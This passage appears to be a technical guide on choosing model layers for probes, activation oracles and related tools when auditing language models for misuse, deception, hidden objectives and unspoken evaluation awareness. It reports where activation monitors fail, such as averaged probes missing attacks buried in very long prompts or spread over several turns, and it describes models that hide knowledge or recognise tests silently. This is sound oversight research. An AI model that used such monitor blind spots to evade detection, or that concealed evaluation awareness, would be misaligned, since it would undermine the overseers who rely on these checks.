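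An auditor of a large language model can rarely follow this advice. Developers seldom publish the training text. Even when they do, the text varies at many levels at once, so the advice doesn't identify one layer to examine. Many concepts that matter in an audit also have no clear level. For example, a model might detect that it is being tested from one stock phrase or from the implausibility of the whole situation.

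The advice also assumes that each level of variation has its own layer, but the image experiments with crops and added classes did not support this assumption.

### One layer, halfway through Gemini

The simplest alternative is to choose a layer near the middle and keep it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

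The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and the tests covered several kinds of input. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts wrongly flagged as attacks and the percentage of attacks missed. The last row is for Gemini itself, prompted to classify each request.

| Classifier | False alarms: ordinary requests | False alarms: harmless security questions | False alarms: very long ordinary prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in very long prompts | Missed: attacks over several turns |
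|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.07 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.04 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring short passage | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

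All four probes read the same middle layer, yet one missed 99 percent of the attacks in long prompts and another missed 3 percent. The difference came from how the probes combined their scores for word fragments. Suppose an attack takes up 100 fragments that score +5 each, in a prompt with 900,000 other fragments that score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that averages over ten fragments at a time and takes the highest result gets +5. An auditor who saw only the first probe's failure might have concluded that the layer did not represent attacks.

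Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, the probe in the fourth row catches about 91 of them and raises about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 78 is real. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set each probe's cutoff. They also tried passing uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8 percent of requests passed on, the combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

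### Deception probes and their training examples

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of layer matters for detecting deception. They used pairs of examples in which a model states the same fact under two instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They trained probes to identify the instruction from the model's activations. The training data excluded the last few tokens of each statement, so the probes could not rely on whether the statement was true.

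Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices, and later repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variation in the probes' performance each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and deceptive instructions | **70.6** | **71.0** |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Set of facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
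| Which parts of the response the probe reads | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, which lie between about half and three-quarters of the way through the model. The small effect of layer therefore holds within that range but may not hold in early layers.

They then fixed the layer at 20 and tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe with the standard instructions averaged 0.689. On one collection, where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, it scored 0.374, so it usually rated the honest responses as more deceptive. The best single probe overall averaged only 0.721.

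Probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. Layer 20 evidently contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in almost every collection, and the standard probe used the wrong direction. Deception may have a low abstraction score, in Yang and colleagues' terms, across these contexts. Some of the near-perfect scores may also come from quirks of a collection that are unrelated to deception. Either way, changing the layer would probably not have been the most useful fix.

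Probes did better when their instructions described a particular kind of deception. For the collection involving pressure, a probe whose instructions mentioned dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The best specialised probes for each collection averaged 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose these probes after seeing the results, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect would do worse.

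### Comparing every layer

A sweep fits a separate probe to each layer and compares their accuracy. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) swept Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using probes that separated deceptive from non-deceptive arguments, in *Caught in the Act*. Accuracy was close to 50 percent in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell slightly towards the output. This supports starting an audit in the middle layers. It also fits the small effect of layer in Gemma, where all three layers examined came after the early ones.

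Probe accuracy also depended on the model. The best probes were at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent in models with more than 7 billion, and passed 90 percent in versions trained for reasoning. Boxo and colleagues also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another, which revealed from 20 directions that encode deception in one model to nearly 100 in others. An auditor who removes only one of these directions therefore leaves information about deception in the model.

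A sweep protects against a poor first guess, but the best layer's measured accuracy tends to be too high. Suppose 40 layers all have a true probe accuracy of 80 percent, and an auditor tests each on 200 examples. Chance alone gives each measurement a typical error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 40 layers would score about 86 percent on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the auditor still needs fresh examples to measure the chosen layer's accuracy.

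Some tools let an auditor sweep the layers without labelled examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into words for the concepts they represent. The original J-lens averages measurements of the network's sensitivity over many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group, and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the J-lens did. The results are preliminary, but a tool like this lets an auditor follow one prompt through the layers without deciding beforehand which concept to look for.

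### Combining layers in one probe

A third option is to let a single probe read everything. If *h*ₖ is the activations of layer *k*, an all-layer linear probe computes

score = *b* + Σ *w*ₖ · *h*ₖ,

with a separate set of weights *w*ₖ for each layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested such probes on conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With every probe set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chats, performance fell as the probes read fewer layers. One explanation is that different layers hold different parts of the evidence. Another is that combining many readings of the same evidence reduces noise.

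An all-layer probe adds little computation. For a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

The larger drawback of the all-layer probe is that it needs more labelled data. By the same figures, it has about 188,000 weights, while a probe on one layer has about 4,000. Developers can train a misuse monitor on thousands of known attacks, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective may have only a few dozen examples, and a probe with so many weights could easily fit chance patterns in them. It is also hard to tell from the weights which layer represents the concept, because when several layers carry the same information, the probe can divide its weights among them in many ways.

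Combining layers therefore works well for a monitor with many examples, but a fixed layer is a better fit when an auditor has only a few. Of these methods, only a sweep shows where a concept is readable. Kramár and colleagues did not test all-layer probes, so it is unclear how much these would improve Gemini's monitors.

### Turning activations into text

Probes can only test for concepts that an auditor has thought of. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles could describe information hidden in fine-tuned models, even though the oracles were trained only on activations from models without that fine-tuning.

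Researchers who use oracles still have to choose a layer, and they have done so in different ways:

- *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses layer 18 in every experiment.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes activations from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through a model, and asks whether the model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. It puts the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the one it read last.
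- *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds activations from every layer into the corresponding layers of the oracle.

An oracle's failure is even harder to interpret than a probe's. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes whether the activations contain a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. A fine-tuned oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, so reading a different layer may not help. Oracles can also give poorly supported answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites earlier findings that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, and that about half of free-text answers are too generic to check.

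Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which serves as a check on the description because leaving out something important should make the reconstruction less accurate. However, nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or readable.

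Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. They also tested AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. An auditor who followed the diversity hypothesis would need that data from the start.

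Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Auditors sometimes know that a developer has fine-tuned a model but not for what purpose. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the purpose can be visible even when the model reads unrelated text. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the average difference in activations,

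*δ* = average of (*h*(after) − *h*(before)),

at each of the first five positions in the text. They used the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations.

They interpreted the difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model and looked at which words the model produced. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

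Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models. With five test prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The method also worked when the fine-tuned models were compared with the original base model, before it had learned to chat, although the difference then included the effects of much more training.

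This is consistent with the "only if" part of the diversity hypothesis, even though the topic became easy to read without varying across the fine-tuning documents, because the trace is not a feature. A cake feature would respond only to texts about cakes, whereas the trace is a shift that is present even when the model reads about something else. A probe on the fine-tuned model alone could not detect a constant shift, because it would be the same in examples with and without cakes.

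Minder and colleagues removed most of the trace by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, which made it more varied. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced the trace significantly. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades were no longer above the level for identifying the broad topic. A constant shift towards cakes improves predictions on documents about cakes but worsens them on other texts, so a model trained on both is less likely to learn one. Consistent with this, removing the shift improved predictions on ordinary text in two of three models.

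Broad fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to chat, left little or no trace, so an auditor can't treat a missing trace as evidence that fine-tuning had no hidden purpose. The experiments also don't show whether the middle layer was the best place to look, since Minder and colleagues concentrated on that layer throughout.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, so they don't have to choose a layer. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the neurons need no labels.

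### Reading a fact and changing it

An auditor who finds an unwanted fact or objective may want to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where information is located did not predict which layer was best to edit.

Researchers used causal tracing to locate facts in the language model GPT-J, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

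1. Run the prompt normally and record the probability of "Seattle" and the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that the probability collapses.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations around one layer.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns.

In this example, the noise reduced the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the activations around layer 15 raised it to 0.46, the tracing effect there would be (0.46 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.5.

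Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer at a time to replace each of 652 facts with a false one. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the edits achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. But facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13), and the correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and knowing where tracing had located the fact added only 0.1 percentage points.

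The edits achieved more than 96 percent of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, which probably explains much of the edited layer's apparent importance. A successful edit is poor evidence that a layer stored the original fact, since an edit at almost any layer can override it.

This result doesn't directly compare reading with editing, because causal tracing measures which activations can restore an answer, not how well a probe can read them. But the steering experiments on emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni showed a similar gap. An auditor therefore has to test interventions at several layers instead of assuming that the most readable layer will work.

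### When every layer fails

If probes fail at every layer, the model may not represent the concept, or it may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read because the concept never varied enough during training. For example, the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained only on true statements memorised the facts but formed no direction for truth. An auditor who searched for that direction and found nothing would have been wrong to conclude that the network lacked the knowledge needed to recognise a false statement.

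A model's answers can mislead in the same way. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

To interpret a failed probe, an auditor can try it on a model that certainly has the concept, such as a copy trained to pursue a known objective. But Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to read. A probe might pass this test by detecting a constant shift and still miss an objective acquired through broad training. Mixing unrelated text into the copy's fine-tuning data makes the test harder and more realistic, as long as the copy still learns the objective. In Llama 3.2 1B, the unrelated text weakened the false facts as well as the trace.

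### A procedure for choosing and validating layers

The following steps apply these findings to an audit that uses probes.

1. Define the concept narrowly, and decide whether the aim is to detect it or to change it. "Lying to a customer under pressure to make a sale" is easier to test than "deception".
2. Collect examples with and without the concept in at least four contexts, such as sales, medicine, programming and casual conversation. Match the examples for topic, length and wording. Use two contexts for training, one for choosing the layer, and keep the fourth for the final test.
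3. Write down a first guess before fitting any probes. If the training or fine-tuning data is available, base the guess on the level at which it varies. Otherwise, guess the middle layer. Comparing such guesses with the results over many audits would also provide evidence about the location claim.
4. Fit the same simple probe at every layer, or at every fourth layer of a very deep model. Use several random seeds, and include a control with shuffled labels.
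5. Compare the layers on the third context. Treat layers as tied if their scores differ by less than the variation between seeds, and choose one from the middle of the tied range. Repeat this for each concept, since the best layers can differ, as they did for the target and the direction of movement in Heist.
6. If there are thousands of labelled examples, train an all-layer probe too, and keep it only if it does better on the third context.
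7. If no layer works, try other ways of combining scores across the text and more specific training examples. Then test the probe on a copy of the model that has learned the concept from mixed data. If the probe fails there as well, the audit has not shown that the original model lacks the concept.
8. Set the cutoff on a large sample of ordinary inputs, according to how many false alarms reviewers can handle. Include harmless inputs on closely related subjects.
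9. To find out whether the model uses the concept, add or remove it at several layers and measure the effect on the output. Choose the layer for any permanent edit from these results, and check that unrelated answers stay the same.
10. Test the finished probe once on the fourth context, including inputs much longer than those in training. Report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of input. If the results lead to changes in the probe, collect a new context for the next test, because the fourth has now influenced the design.
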